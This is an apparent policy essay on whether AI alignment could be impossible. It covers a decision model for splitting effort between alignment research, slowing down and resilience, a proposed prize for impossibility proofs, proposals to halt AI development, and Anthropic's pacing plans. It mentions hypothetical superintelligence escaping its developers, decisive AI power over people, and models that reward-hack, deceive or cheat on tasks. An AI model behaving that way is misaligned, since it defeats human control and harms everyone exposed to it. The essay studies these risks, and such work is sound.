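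Developers of a superintelligence may not get a second attempt at making it safe, as engineers did when they added brakes to earlier designs. A method that aligned the previous model might fail on a much more capable one for a reason that a few months of tinkering would fix, but the developers won't have those months if the new model escapes first. A company might also know how to align its system but skip the work because a rival is close behind.

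Suppose haste reduces the chance of avoiding a catastrophe in the easy world from 97% to 90%. Doubling alignment research would then add three percentage points in that world instead of one, and doubling the effort to slow down might add five instead of none. With the probabilities in the top row, the best share for slowing down rises from 29% to 44%, so even the optimist should spend more on it than on anything else.

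### A prize for proving impossibility

Another option is to find out whether alignment is possible. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it wouldn't. The forum post *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* describes a world where the answer was yes. The first test there would have killed everyone if nobody had done the calculation. But once governments knew the danger, they could have locked up the world's uranium and punished anyone who enriched it, and humanity might have survived.

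The post proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for proving that alignment is impossible. If nobody can prove it, the money stays unspent, and failed attempts might still reveal which approaches to alignment are hopeless or promising. In the discussion, the post's author agreed that proving alignment possible should win the prize too. He wants the organisation offering the prize to define "alignment" and "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) after consulting experts, and expects this to be harder than raising the money.

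Remmelt Ellen, who thinks that self-maintaining machines would inevitably drift towards killing us, has made a similar appeal. Ellen points out that the funder Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists, and asks whether a few million should go to investigating whether none does. Otherwise, Ellen argues, researchers may be like the inventors who kept building new perpetual motion machines. One reader replied that two decades without a solution is weak evidence of impossibility, because many basic problems in other fields took longer to solve.

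The decision model suggests that a proof that alignment is impossible could be worth a lot. Suppose people have divided their budget as in the middle row, and then learn that alignment is impossible. The best split is now 77% for slowing or stopping and 23% for resilience, and switching to it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by nearly 13 percentage points. If there is a 20% chance that alignment is impossible, and a 10% chance in that case that the prize produces a proof that persuades people to switch, the expected gain is about a quarter of a percentage point. That would be very cheap at $10 million. But the 10% is a guess, and it depends on persuading people as well as on finding a proof.

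### What would the proof have to show?

The post's author imagines a senator confronting an AI company's chief executive with a proof that nobody can guarantee human control. A commenter suggested that the executive would probably say the proof's assumptions don't apply to the company's system. To rule out that answer, a theorem would have to show that the systems people will actually build can't be aligned well enough to be safe.

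A proof that *perfect* alignment is impossible doesn't meet the first requirement. As another commenter put it, such a proof probably won't stop a developer who is 99.9% certain that a system is aligned. That may not be certain enough, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, but the proof wouldn't rule out reaching 99.9999%. And if the world already agreed that nobody should launch a powerful AI without a mathematical guarantee, most of the policy argument would be over before anyone proved that such guarantees were impossible.

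Ellen suggests a better standard, which is to show that nobody can establish that the long-term risk of human extinction is below some acceptable percentage. This allows for imperfection, but a system might be safe enough even if nobody can establish that it is. Yao also allows for some error and argues that checking whether a system is safe is still intractable in the worst case. However, a developer only has to check one system.

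The second requirement is difficult to meet because nobody knows what developers will build, and a proof about neural networks might not apply to other designs. One commenter on the prize compared this to a proof that rules out atomic bombs but not hydrogen bombs. A proof about every possible intelligence would avoid this problem, but it would also have to cover humans, some of whom are kind. The post's author replied that even a very moral person might not stay trustworthy after becoming 20,000 times faster, which is a reasonable worry but not a proof.

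People may also disagree about what a correct theorem means. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that, under certain conditions, supply can equal demand in every market at once. Some people concluded that the result was useless for policy because the conditions were so unrealistic, while others concluded that real markets probably worked very well too.

A theorem can be useful without settling whether alignment is possible. Nayebi uses the lower bound on communication to argue that developers should limit how many tasks and agents they try to align. He also suggests leaving the main model unchanged and filtering its outputs, much as Melo and colleagues propose. A company following this advice might drop a plan to align one assistant with everyone on everything, and build a filter for the few actions that could kill someone.

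### Halting until when?

Pessimists about alignment disagree widely about policy. MIRI says that alignment is not on track to be solved in time, and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development until it is solved. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using current, safe AI until development can continue without the risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also describes a halt, possibly lasting decades, until researchers are justifiably confident that it is safe to resume.

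All three proposals describe the halt as lasting until something happens, which assumes that it can happen. If alignment is impossible, a temporary halt has no natural end. Halting may still be the best policy in that case, but a permanent halt needs a different design. If a halt has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 55% chance of lasting 30 years but less than a 2% chance of lasting 200. Its supporters would have to make it more stable over time, for example by finding safer ways to provide the medicines and other benefits people had hoped to get from advanced AI.

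Großmann criticises MIRI for treating alignment as something people can solve once and for all. He thinks waiting for a solution that may never come could delay measures that are already needed, and he wants to invest now in making institutions more resilient. In his view, AI developers and public bodies should be ready to respond together when, for example, AI agents flood an office with submissions. Investing in resilience is worthwhile in all three worlds. But resilience works only as long as no AI system gains decisive power over people, so if alignment is impossible, resilience can't replace a decision not to build superintelligence.

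Ending alignment research would make sense only if it were certain that alignment is impossible, and research is one of the main ways to find out. Anthropic said in a 2023 statement that in the pessimistic scenario, the failure of its safety techniques would be a key sign that the problem can't be solved, and that tests exposing those failures would help convince others.

### Slowing down without an answer

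Some policies can be adopted without knowing whether alignment is possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, along with speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), he recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days for now, and has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

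People can support slower development whether they expect alignment to be easy, hard or impossible, but they may disagree about how much slower it should be. Amodei opposes a complete pause, partly because he believes that safe AI is possible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible choice is to stop the car. He assumes, optimistically, that a takeoff of self-improving AI would take six more generations of models. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add 84 days, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Such delays could help if researchers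 nearly have a solution, but would not help much if they need decades.

Governments can also prepare to halt AI development without committing to a halt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* calls the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt an "Off Switch", and argues that even people who disagree about whether to halt should want humanity to be able to do so.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. That promise would mean more if the company stated in advance what evidence would change its mind. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project building advanced AI track reward hacking, deception and jailbreaks, and regularly reassess its chances of success. If remedies keep working as models grow, that would suggest alignment is relatively easy. If they stop working, the project could halt before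 a catastrophe. A company might commit to stop training larger models if two successive generations each cheat more than the one before on the same tasks, despite extra work to prevent it. But good results would be harder to interpret because, as Anthropic warned in 2023, the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist.
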